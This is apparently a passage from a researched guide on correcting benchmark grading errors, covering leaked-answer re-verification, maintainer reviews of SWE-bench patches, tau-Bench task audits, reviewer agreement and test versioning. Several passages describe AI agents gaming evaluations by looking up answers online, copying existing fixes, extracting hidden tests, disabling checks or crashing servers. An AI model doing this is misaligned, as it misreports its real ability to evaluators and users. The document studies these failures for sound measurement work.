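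Rerunning a question takes more work than marking the answer wrong, and it helps only if the evaluator has removed the leak. The choice hardly matters for three answers out of 1,266, but it would have mattered a great deal for Sol. Anthropic re-verified only the best single-agent setup for each model, so the scores for other setups may still include answers that the improved system would reject.

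Anthropic used a similar process for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged transcripts in which Opus 4.6 seemed to have found answers online, and people reviewed those transcripts and re-graded the confirmed cases as incorrect. An improved detection system later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject

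Some passes involve no leak and no trick, but an expert would still reject the work. METR (2026) studied this on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good code. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written them.

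The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as its baseline, dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average about 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

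Only some of these rejections point to grading errors. If a maintainer finds that a patch doesn't fix the bug or breaks other code, the patch hasn't met the benchmark's requirements and a reviewer should downgrade it. But the maintainers rejected many patches for code quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't match the project. Those patches met the benchmark's requirements, which don't cover code quality.

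Another reason not to turn the maintainers' decisions directly into grades is that the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so the same standard would fail many of the benchmark's own reference solutions. Some of these rejections were over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. But when METR applied that looser standard to the AI patches, they still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, so finishing touches can't explain the whole gap.

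The models also got only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) had similar results. AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and often wrote code that worked but wasn't easily usable as it was. METR picked one attempt per task at random and checked it for problems with function, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general quality. The two studies' figures are not comparable, because METR's own staff reviewed the earlier attempts without a human baseline, and the human versions of those changes averaged over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study.

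Evaluators who want to know whether a model's code is ready to use should report a maintainer's judgement as a second score. Downgrading only the patches that someone happened to review would mix automated results and maintainer judgements in one score.

### Whether a shortcut that works is a success

One argument against taking away a pass is that people look things up at work, and an employer rarely minds if a programmer finds the fix online. On this view, an agent that copies the fix has succeeded, and taking away its pass makes the test less realistic. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accepts part of this argument, saying that for some tasks full internet access may be necessary or may be the most realistic way to measure what a model can do. CAISI also considered it legitimate for agents to consult software documentation or a public database of factored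 numbers.

o3 could copy the fix on SWE-bench Verified only because someone had already repaired the bug. When a company gives an agent a new bug, there is no fix to copy. It is therefore useful to ask whether the same method would work on a new problem of the kind the score is supposed to represent. Reading the documentation would still work, but copying an old fix or extracting a hidden test would not, and disabling a check would leave the user with broken software. Crashing a server with random data may work on other servers, but it doesn't show that the agent can exploit a particular vulnerability.

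Whether a shortcut should count as a pass depends on the purpose of the test. Sol's skill at extracting hidden tests might be what a security evaluation should measure, but it is a poor guide to how long a software project Sol can complete. Counting shortcuts also distorts comparisons between models. If two models are equally good at fixing bugs but only one looks up the answers, that one will score higher.

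The strongest objection to a downgrade is that the instructions never forbade the shortcut. CAISI admits that its Cybench instructions did not forbid models from looking up flags, and that its CVE-Bench instructions did not require them to use the specified vulnerability. An evaluator who refuses to fail a model for breaking an unstated format rule should be equally reluctant to accuse it of breaking an unstated rule about shortcuts. CAISI answers that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model should have understood it.

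That answer justifies leaving the pass out of the score, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had known the rule. CAISI has since added the missing rules to its instructions, including a warning that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. When the original instructions allowed the shortcut, the fairest correction is to state the rule, close the loophole and rerun the task for every model. If that is impossible, the evaluator can report the score with and without the disputed passes.

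## Who reviews, under what rules, and how far reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether "light blue" counts as "blue", or whether a copied fix counts as a success, because these are partly matters of judgement. The adjusted score then depends on who reviewed the answers and what they knew. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied this problem for longer than AI evaluators have, and most of the safeguards against it come from their work.

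### How discretion changes a score

A reviewer who writes the rules after reading the answers can unintentionally choose rules that produce the expected score. The choice of rule can move a score by eight points or more, as the matching rules for MATH-500 showed. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. Using four common kinds of freedom in collecting and analysing data produced a statistically significant effect 61% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

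Honest analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, and the teams' prior beliefs did little to explain the difference.

Stopping early is a less obvious source of bias. Suppose a reviewer is correcting ten wrong grades, each equally likely to be a false fail or a false pass. After all ten corrections, the score will be higher than before about 38% of the time. A reviewer who stops as soon as the score is one pass above its starting value will end up with a higher score about 75% of the time, even though every correction was right.

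Knowing which model wrote an answer can also affect the ruling, because a reviewer may read a doubtful answer more generously if they expect that model to do well. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined this kind of bias in 21 medical trials where two people judged each patient's outcome and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received. The assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. The bias came from a small number of patients, so the two assessors could agree on most cases and still reach different conclusions about the treatment.

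Later evidence is less clear. Helene Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials that used blinding with trials that didn't, and found no average difference in estimated treatment effects. But those trials may have differed in other ways. The 2012 study compared two judgements of the same patients, which is much closer to re-grading stored answers.

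A reviewer with a stake in the result also has a motive to look for wrong grades. The ones that an Anthropic researcher reported on CORE-Bench were real, but nobody had the same reason to look for them in the other entries.

### A procedure for reviewers

These safeguards work best in a fixed order:

1. Write the rules, and decide how many answers to read, before opening the answers under review. Reviewers can draft the rules on a separate set of transcripts.
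2. Shuffle together answers from all the models, passes as well as failures.
3. Hide the model names and the automatic grades.
4. Have two reviewers grade every answer separately, with "unsure" as an option.
5. Give the disputed answers to a third reviewer who hasn't seen the first two grades.
6. Reveal the model names and calculate the score only when all the grades are final.

The first step is the hardest to follow strictly, because reviewers keep finding faults that nobody expected. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading examples, and narrowing the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. People should then check the resulting labels, if possible on transcripts that were not used to write the conditions. A reviewer who still needs a new rule halfway through can write it down and apply it to every answer, including those already graded.

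Hiding the model's identity from reviewers is harder for agents than for short answers, because a transcript may reveal the model through its writing style or the names of the scaffold's tools. Evaluators can check whether the blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess the model after grading. Hiding the automatic grade is easier, and it makes reviewers grade the answer instead of looking for reasons to keep or overturn a grade.

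The third reviewer is worth adding if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer rules correctly on 90% of doubtful answers. Two reviewers will agree on 82% of the answers, and if a third settles the rest, 97% of the final rulings will be correct. If all three misread the instructions in the same way, the extra reviewers won't catch the resulting mistakes.

For the same reason, running one model twice is a poor substitute for a second reviewer. Mohl and colleagues ran a GPT-5.4 scanner several times on the same transcripts to look for leaked answers. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 between the runs but only 0.50 between the scanner and people.

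### The audit of τ-Bench Airline

The May 2026 audit by Kirgis and colleagues shows how much can depend on reviewers' rules. In τ-Bench Airline, a language model plays the customer, and the agent must look up and change bookings while following the airline's written policy. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. With k = 5, an agent that succeeds on four of five attempts gets no credit for that task.

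The researchers based their rubric on the tasks that agents almost never passed. Two LLM judges applied it to failed runs, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. The rubric has five steps:

1. If the run was not a failure, stop and report no fault in the benchmark.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, stop. Small deviations where the policy is ambiguous don't count as breaking it.
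3. If the agent ignored or contradicted the customer's main requirements, and ambiguity can't explain this, stop.
4. Look for a fault in the benchmark. The answer key may conflict with the policy or with what the database returned, or the request may have several reasonable readings when the key accepts only one. If there is no such fault, stop.
5. Report a fault only if the run passed all these checks and the fault is the best explanation for the failure.

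The audit found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by including a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a passenger's date of birth that differed between the key and the database. Excluding these 25 tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

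The rubric sensibly has judges check the agent's conduct before the answer key, so they can't excuse an agent that broke the policy by finding a flaw elsewhere. But some of the safeguards above are missing. The researchers developed the rubric on the same 50 tasks they later judged. They report withholding each run's result from the LLM judges, but giving judges only failed runs reveals the result anyway. They also argue that log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation, and a large correction supports that argument.

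The first step has the biggest effect because it limits the review to failures, which introduces the one-sided bias described earlier. If agents that did nothing useful pass a task, and no agent fails it unfairly, the rubric can't flag the task. This is a real risk on τ-Bench Airline, where the empty-response agent passed many tasks.

### A second audit of the same tasks

A team at Amazon AGI had already audited the same benchmark (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, *SABER*, 2025). They reviewed every task by hand instead of starting from failed runs, and corrected the answer keys of 24 Airline tasks. In one, the key included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. In three others, the keys required no action, so an agent that did nothing would have passed, but the auditors decided that it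 should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight.

Kirgis and colleagues learned of this audit only after finishing their own, so the comparison is a fair test of how far two teams agree:

| | Flagged by Amazon | Not flagged by Amazon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Not flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

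kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kirgis and colleagues flagged 50% of the tasks and Amazon flagged 48%. If the two had flagged tasks at random at those rates, both would have flagged 0.50 × 0.48 = 24% of the tasks and neither would have flagged 0.50 × 0.52 = 26%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Observed agreement was 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 tasks, with a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.85.

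The correction for chance matters most when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag two tasks out of 50, and they flag different ones. They agree on 46 tasks, or 92%, but they haven't agreed on a single fault, and kappa is slightly below zero.

A kappa of 0.64 is good evidence that most of the flagged tasks were faulty and not just hard. The overlap was 20 tasks, compared with about 12 expected from random flagging. Nine tasks remain disputed, and the published lists suggest several reasons for such disputes.

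One reason reviewers disagree is oversight. According to Kirgis and colleagues, tasks 45 and 46 have the same fault, but Amazon flagged only task 46. Another reason is that the teams were looking for different things. One of Amazon's corrections removes unnecessary flight searches and a calculation from the answer key. τ-Bench grades by comparing the final state of the database, which these steps don't change, so the correction should not affect any grade. Reviewers using a rubric that starts from unfair failures would therefore have no reason to flag it.

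Some corrections are open to dispute. In one τ-Bench task, the customer claims someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. Under the original key, the agent should look up the booking and leave it unchanged, while under Amazon's corrected key it should cancel the booking. A second reviewer might well prefer the original, since some τ-Bench customers are designed to keep asking for exceptions and the task may be testing whether the agent gives in.

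The Amazon team also had a stake in the result, because *SABER* presents their method for making agents more reliable. On the Airline tasks, GPT-5's gain from the method fell from 17.3 points to 3.1 after the corrections, and the average gain across three models fell from 12.0 points to 10.3. These figures don't support Cuadron and colleagues' claim that the gains are consistently larger on the corrected benchmark, and the corrections do not seem to have favoured the team's method. The team also published the old and new key for each task, so others can check the corrections one by one.

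### Where the doubling comes from

The score doubled only because removing the faulty tasks halved the denominator. As the first section noted, the average number of tasks passed went from 10.4 to 10.0. Across all 13 agents, an agent had passed a removed task on all five attempts in only about five of a possible 325 cases. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless interpret the doubling as ability that the faulty tasks had hidden, and conclude that the original test understated the agents' capability by about half.

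Removing tasks that agents fail raises the score on any test, whether or not the tasks are faulty. A second audit also flagged 20 of the 25 removed tasks as faulty, so most of the removals were probably justified. If so, 40% is a better estimate of how often agents succeed on sound tasks. But that figure measures the hidden ability only if the agents would have done equally well on repaired versions of the removed tasks, and excluding those tasks can't test whether they would.

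Results from single attempts are more modest. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports the accuracy of 13 agents on two versions of the test. The scores average 44.4% on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks and 62.0% on its *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version, which has 26 tasks. The 24 removed tasks are probably the ones Amazon corrected, since the number matches and the page links to *SABER*. If the agents are the same on both pages, they passed the removed tasks on about 25% of attempts.

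Those occasional passes count towards single-attempt accuracy but rarely help pass^5, because an agent with a 25% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row only about one time in a thousand. The faulty tasks therefore lowered single-attempt accuracy by a bit more than a quarter and pass^5 by about half. Much of the doubling comes from using a measure that credits a task only if every attempt succeeds.

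The cleaned version also doesn't make the agents look more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always gets the same result on a given task and 0 for one that succeeds half the time on every task. The leaderboard's average is 0.52 both with all 50 tasks and with the 26 in the cleaned version.

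Amazon's audit provides the test that exclusion can't, because the team repaired the tasks and ran the models again:

| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |

These figures are averages of three runs and exclude Amazon's own method. The mean rises from 48.6% to 69.8%, proportionally similar to the leaderboard's rise from 44.4% to 62.0%. This is much better evidence of hidden ability, because the models had to pass the repaired tasks to get credit for them. Some of the gain may come from the tasks becoming easier, though. The team found that 31 of the 50 original instructions lacked enough detail, and the added detail may have helped the models as well as removing ambiguity.

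#### The score under each list of exclusions

The nine disputed tasks matter more than a kappa of 0.64 might suggest. The published totals don't give pass^5 for each task, but they limit the possible scores under other exclusions. Agents averaged 10.0 successes on the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept and about 0.4 on the 25 they removed. Four of the kept tasks are on Amazon's list, so removing them could lower an agent's total by zero to four successes.

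| Tasks excluded | Tasks left | Average tasks passed five times out of five | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10.4 | 20.8% |
| The 25 flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | 25 | 10.0 | 40.0% |
| The 24 flagged by Amazon | 26 | 6.0 to 10.4 | 23% to 40% |
| The 20 flagged by both | 30 | 10.0 to 10.4 | 33% to 35% |
| The 29 flagged by either | 21 | 6.0 to 10.0 | 29% to 48% |

Every list raises the score, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Under Amazon's list, average pass^5 could have risen by as little as two points and could not have exceeded 40%. Excluding only the tasks that both teams flagged gives about 34%, which has the advantage of not depending on either team's disputed rulings. The full logs would give exact figures instead of these ranges.

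### Agreement on doubtful answers

While the τ-Bench teams judged tasks, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, tested how well two people agree on individual answers. Their study used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, to test whether filtering old passages by relevance shortens the prompt.

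The model that wrote the answers first graded them itself and passed four that were plainly non-answers. The researchers therefore had another model re-grade all 877 distinct answers without seeing the original grades or which method had produced each answer. This changed 94 grades, 84 of them from incorrect to correct.

Two people then checked a sample of these new grades. The researchers drew 100 answers at random, added 25 whose automatic grade was unresolved or strongly affected the study's results, and shuffled them together. The graders worked separately and did not know how any answer had been selected. They saw the question, the reference answer, the response and the grading instructions.

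| | Both graders gave a definite grade | They agreed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 96 | 89 | 92.7% | 0.79 |
| Whole packet | 120 | 103 | 85.8% | 0.63 |

The difference between the rows comes entirely from the 24 answers that the researchers picked deliberately. The graders agreed on 14 of them (58%). Most human re-grading concentrates on answers like these, which someone has flagged as doubtful or important. A high kappa from a random sample may therefore give a misleading impression of how reliable the overrides are. Reporting agreement separately for the answers whose grades were open to change is more informative.

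The graders discussed the 22 answers on which their first grades differed, still without seeing the automatic grade. Mohl and colleagues also settled ambiguous cases by discussion. Discussion is easier than finding a third reviewer and can expose a misreading, but one person may simply persuade the other, so agreement should be measured with the grades from before the discussion.

The two human graders' settled judgements matched the automatic grades on 92 of 99 answers in the random sample, and the humans were stricter in six of the seven disagreements. In five disagreements, all on the same question, the model wrote that it had found nothing relevant and then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automatic grader passed these answers because its instructions, read literally, required only that the reference answer be present, while the humans failed them.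 One more sentence in the instructions would have resolved all five disagreements.

Knight and colleagues then replaced the automatic grades with the human ones and repeated the analysis. Their main finding had been that the filter changed only one of 75 prompts, and under every version of the human grades it changed at most two. For a second filter, the count fell from 20 to between eight and 19, depending on how they applied the human grades. Kappa alone could not have shown that the same disagreements would matter for the second result but not the first.

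## Applying the correction and keeping results comparable

Once reviewers confirm that a grade is wrong, the evaluator can override it, repair the grader and re-score every stored answer, remove the task, or correct the task and rerun the models. These options differ in the resources they require and in how they affect other models' scores.

| Correction | Cost | Other models' scores | When it fits |
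|---|---|---|---|
| Override the grade | Minutes of a person's time per answer, again for each new model | Unchanged | The case is rare, or nobody can write a rule for it |
| Repair the grader or answer key, then re-score | Some programming and a little computing | Any of them can rise or fall | The fault follows a pattern and the answers are stored |
| Remove the task | Almost nothing | Nearly all of them change, because there are fewer tasks | The task is impossible, or experts can't agree on its answer |
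| Correct the task and run it again | New runs for every model | All of them may change, but some old models are no longer available | The models never had a fair attempt |

### Overriding a grade or repairing the grader

An override applies to one stored answer. If a reviewer marks "blue" correct when the key is "light blue", the next model to write "blue" will still fail until somebody notices. The same model may also fail on its next run if it writes "pale blue". A repaired grader is a rule that anyone with the code can apply to any answer, including those from future models. The same answer will get the same grade each time, even when the rule is wrong. This is less true of an LLM judge, because the repaired instructions may work differently after the provider updates the judge.

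Manual overrides take much longer when there are many models. If a fault affects eight tasks and each ruling takes ten minutes, reviewing one model takes 80 minutes and reviewing 50 takes about 67 hours. A reviewer who can state the ruling as a general rule can usually add it to the grader or the answer key instead, for example by listing "blue" as an accepted answer. If the rule needs human judgement every time, a person should grade that task for every model.

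Changing a failure to a success always raises an average score, but it can lower a time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this on the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very easy tasks. Changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success lowered the 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can reach 50% at a longer task length. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, almost doubled. An evaluator who overrides grades in a time horizon evaluation has to refit the curve and can't assume whether the time horizon will rise or fall.

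Before adopting a repaired grader, the evaluator should run both versions over all the stored answers and read the cases where they disagree. Suppose ten models have each answered 500 tasks, and the repair changes 60 of the 5,000 grades, 52 from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail. The evaluator can read those 60 answers in an afternoon and see whether the new rule now accepts answers like "Not Paris but Lyon" when the correct answer is Paris. Answers that both versions grade wrongly won't be among the 60, so the evaluator still needs to check a random sample to estimate the remaining errors.

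Re-scoring also depends on what the evaluator saved. A matching rule needs only the text of the answer, but a grader that inspects files or a database needs those too. If the evaluator deleted the agent's workspace after the run, the only options left are to override the score, remove it or run the task again.

### Removing a task or running it again

To recalculate scores after removing a task, the evaluator needs every model's result on that task. If an older model has only a published total, nobody can calculate its score on the smaller test. Removing a task can also raise scores without any agent having solved more tasks, as happened on τ-Bench.

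Removing tasks can affect models very differently, even when nothing is wrong with the tasks. When METR left out the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public, most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on a few long research-engineering tasks, and its scores on those seemed legitimate. Evaluators should therefore choose which tasks to remove based on the tasks' faults, before calculating how the removal changes the ranking.

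If the evaluator rewrites a task's instructions, the old answers no longer count because the models were answering a different question, and the models have to be run again. According to METR, evaluating one model on its time-horizon tasks takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. The evaluator can avoid most of those runs by rerunning only the rewritten tasks, if the model and the scaffold are unchanged.

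A change in the surrounding software can affect the result as much as the correction does. When METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same old tasks in both. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is random variation, since only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different task scores between the two. But if METR had also repaired a few tasks for this comparison, readers could easily have attributed the changes to the repairs. To isolate the effect of a repair, an evaluator has to run the old and new tasks with the same software.

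### The case for leaving a flawed grader alone

Some evaluators prefer to leave a flawed grader unchanged. They reason that every model faces the same errors, so the ranking should hold, and that new scores stay comparable with published ones. Leaving the grader alone also prevents evaluators from choosing corrections that favour a particular model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always judge outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. But evaluators can follow this advice just as well by re-scoring every model with a repaired grader as by keeping the flawed one.

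Grading errors don't change the order of two models on average if the grader rejects the same share of each model's correct answers and accepts the same share of each model's wrong ones. The gap between their scores still shrinks.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the grader is faulty on 20 of the hardest. Models A and B each solve 64 of the 80 other tasks. On the 20 faulty tasks, A solves 16 and B solves 10, so A is better by six points. The scores depend on what the grader does with those 26 correct answers:

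| What the grader does on the 20 faulty tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every correct answer | 80 | 74 | +6 |
| Rejects half of each model's correct answers | 72 | 69 | +3 |
| Rejects every correct answer | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Rejects unrounded numbers (12 from A, two from B) | 68 | 72 | −4 |

In the third row, the grader treats both models the same way, and A's lead still disappears. A, the stronger model, loses more because its advantage was on the tasks where the grader fails. In the last row, the order reverses because of a difference unrelated to ability. A calculates its answers with a program that prints every digit, while B usually rounds.

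An error shared by all models can still affect their scores unequally. Until March 2026, METR's curve fit mistakenly applied the same penalty to every model, which made each curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Fixing the mistake reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. Even if the mistake never changed the models' order, it made progress look faster than it was. METR could fix it without new runs because the pass/fail results were sound.

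METR had also found a bug in the scoring of HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its time-horizon tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a 2025 post by METR, report that the bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They give no figures for other models, so the effect on the ranking is unclear. On the older version of the test, METR estimated 138 minutes for GPT-5, 122 for Sonnet 4.5 and 114 for Claude Opus 4.1. A 16% error in one of these estimates is larger than the gap to the closest model, but much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5 ran from 59 to 252 minutes, so the order of the three models was unreliable even without the bug.

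An evaluator can still reasonably keep a flawed grader for a while, for example until a comparison already under way is finished. If the answers from older models are lost, the evaluator can grade new models with both versions of the grader, using the old version for comparisons with older models and the new one for everything else. Correcting only one model's score is worse than correcting none, which is the problem with the single re-graded CORE-Bench entry.

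### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released a new version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of how long a person would need, and 13 had both. METR generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. It also increased the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

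METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR lists these seven models with an estimate under both versions:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
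|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These models stayed in the same order, which gives some support to the view that rankings hold even when tests are imperfect, but the gaps between them changed a lot. GPT-5's time horizon went from 16 to 59 times that of the later GPT-4 model. Because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. That raises the implied yearly growth in time horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold.

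Most of the difference between the old and new estimates of AI progress comes from measuring largely the same models with a different set of tasks, so it is easy to mistake for news about AI itself. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the faster estimates as the most relevant part of the update for people who follow the field. The new estimate may well be better, and METR considers the new suite an improvement overall. It also acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

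These figures can't show how much the scoring errors mattered, because METR changed the scoring, the tasks, the time estimates and the software in one release. METR attributes most of the change in the figures to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. Releasing the repairs first, as a separate version with the old task list, would have isolated their effect, but it would also have required another round of runs for any task with new instructions.

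METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new version, so it could not compare the two versions over the whole period since 2019. Instead, it joined the old estimates for those models to the new estimates for later models, and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. This is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because the estimates for both GPT-4 models fell by more than a third on the new version. If the estimates for the three older models would also have fallen, the true trend on the new tasks is steeper than the joined one.

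### When to retire a test: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself the result of a correction. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three experts independently checking each one, and kept 500. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

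Its audit covered the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. Of the problems audited, 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

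About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. The best model was failing only about 95 problems, so there was little room left for a higher score to clearly mean a better model. Still, OpenAI could have dealt with the faults by removing the 82 problems and recalculating every score.

Removal would not have solved the second issue OpenAI found, which was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models over up to 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced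 the parameter.

Faulty tests make this kind of memory more valuable. Suppose two models each solve 369 of the 418 problems that the audit did not find faulty. One also passes 31 of the 82 faulty problems from memory, while the other passes none. The first scores 80% and the second 73.8%, but removing the faulty problems puts both at 88.3%. Memory may also have helped on the other 418 problems, and re-grading can't correct for that, because a remembered fix can be identical to one the model worked out itself and even a perfect grader would pass both.

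Correction is worthwhile as long as the main problem is wrong grades. Once many correct grades no longer measure what the test was meant to measure, the evaluator needs new tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. The audit doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memorization, so it casts more doubt on small differences between top models than on the large gains of earlier years. OpenAI also competes on this test, which is a reason to give its published evidence more weight than its recommendation.

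Retiring a test ends a series of comparable results, and the replacement may be no better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that recommendation because the audit mentioned earlier found about 30% of the tasks broken. It also reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The automated review left only 531 tasks unflagged, and the human review left only 482, so the model must have passed at least 56 tasks flagged as broken by the first review, or 105 by the second. Some of those passes may be genuine, but others may come from tests that accept incomplete work, so removing the broken tasks could lower a model's score as well as raise it.

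### Version numbers for tests and graders

Readers can use version numbers to see which scores they can compare. The test and the grader need separate numbers because they can change independently. In the first section's example of ten capital cities, a model scored 8 with the strict grader and would have scored 9 with the looser one. If the evaluator labels these scores "grader 1.0" and "grader 1.1", both are accurate reports on the same ten answers. Without the labels, a reader might think the model had improved.

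The test needs a new version number whenever someone adds, removes or rewrites a task. The grader needs one whenever a change to its code, settings or answer key could alter the grade of any answer, even if no stored answer is affected yet. For an LLM judge, the version should also identify the exact model and full instructions. Software developers commonly change the first number when an update breaks compatibility and the second when it doesn't. Evaluators can likewise change the first number when old and new scores are no longer comparable. By that standard, Time Horizon 1.1 should arguably have been numbered 2.0.

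METR keeps the results of versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side on its website, with public data, code and a dated list of updates. But the version number alone doesn't identify every result. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a mistake in its curve fit on 3 March, and both the old and new figures belong to version 1.1, so a time horizon quoted from that period needs a date as well as a version number. A separate version number for the analysis would avoid this.

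Scores from a new version also need to be comparable with scores from the old one. If only the grader has changed, the evaluator can re-score the stored answers to give every model a score under both versions. If the tasks have changed, the evaluator has to run some models on both versions. METR's changes ranged from −57% to +55%, so a conversion factor can't replace those runs. They are easiest to do while the old models are still available, and evaluators may soon need to repeat them. A month after the release of Time Horizon 1.1, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged test as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already passed most of its tasks.

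## When a low score is the reassuring result

Developers usually want their models to score well, so the main worry about re-grading is that it makes scores too high. With tests of dangerous capabilities, the main worry is scores that are too low. These tests measure, for example, whether a model can break into computer systems or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Developers often set a threshold in advance, and a score below it supports releasing the model without extra safeguards.

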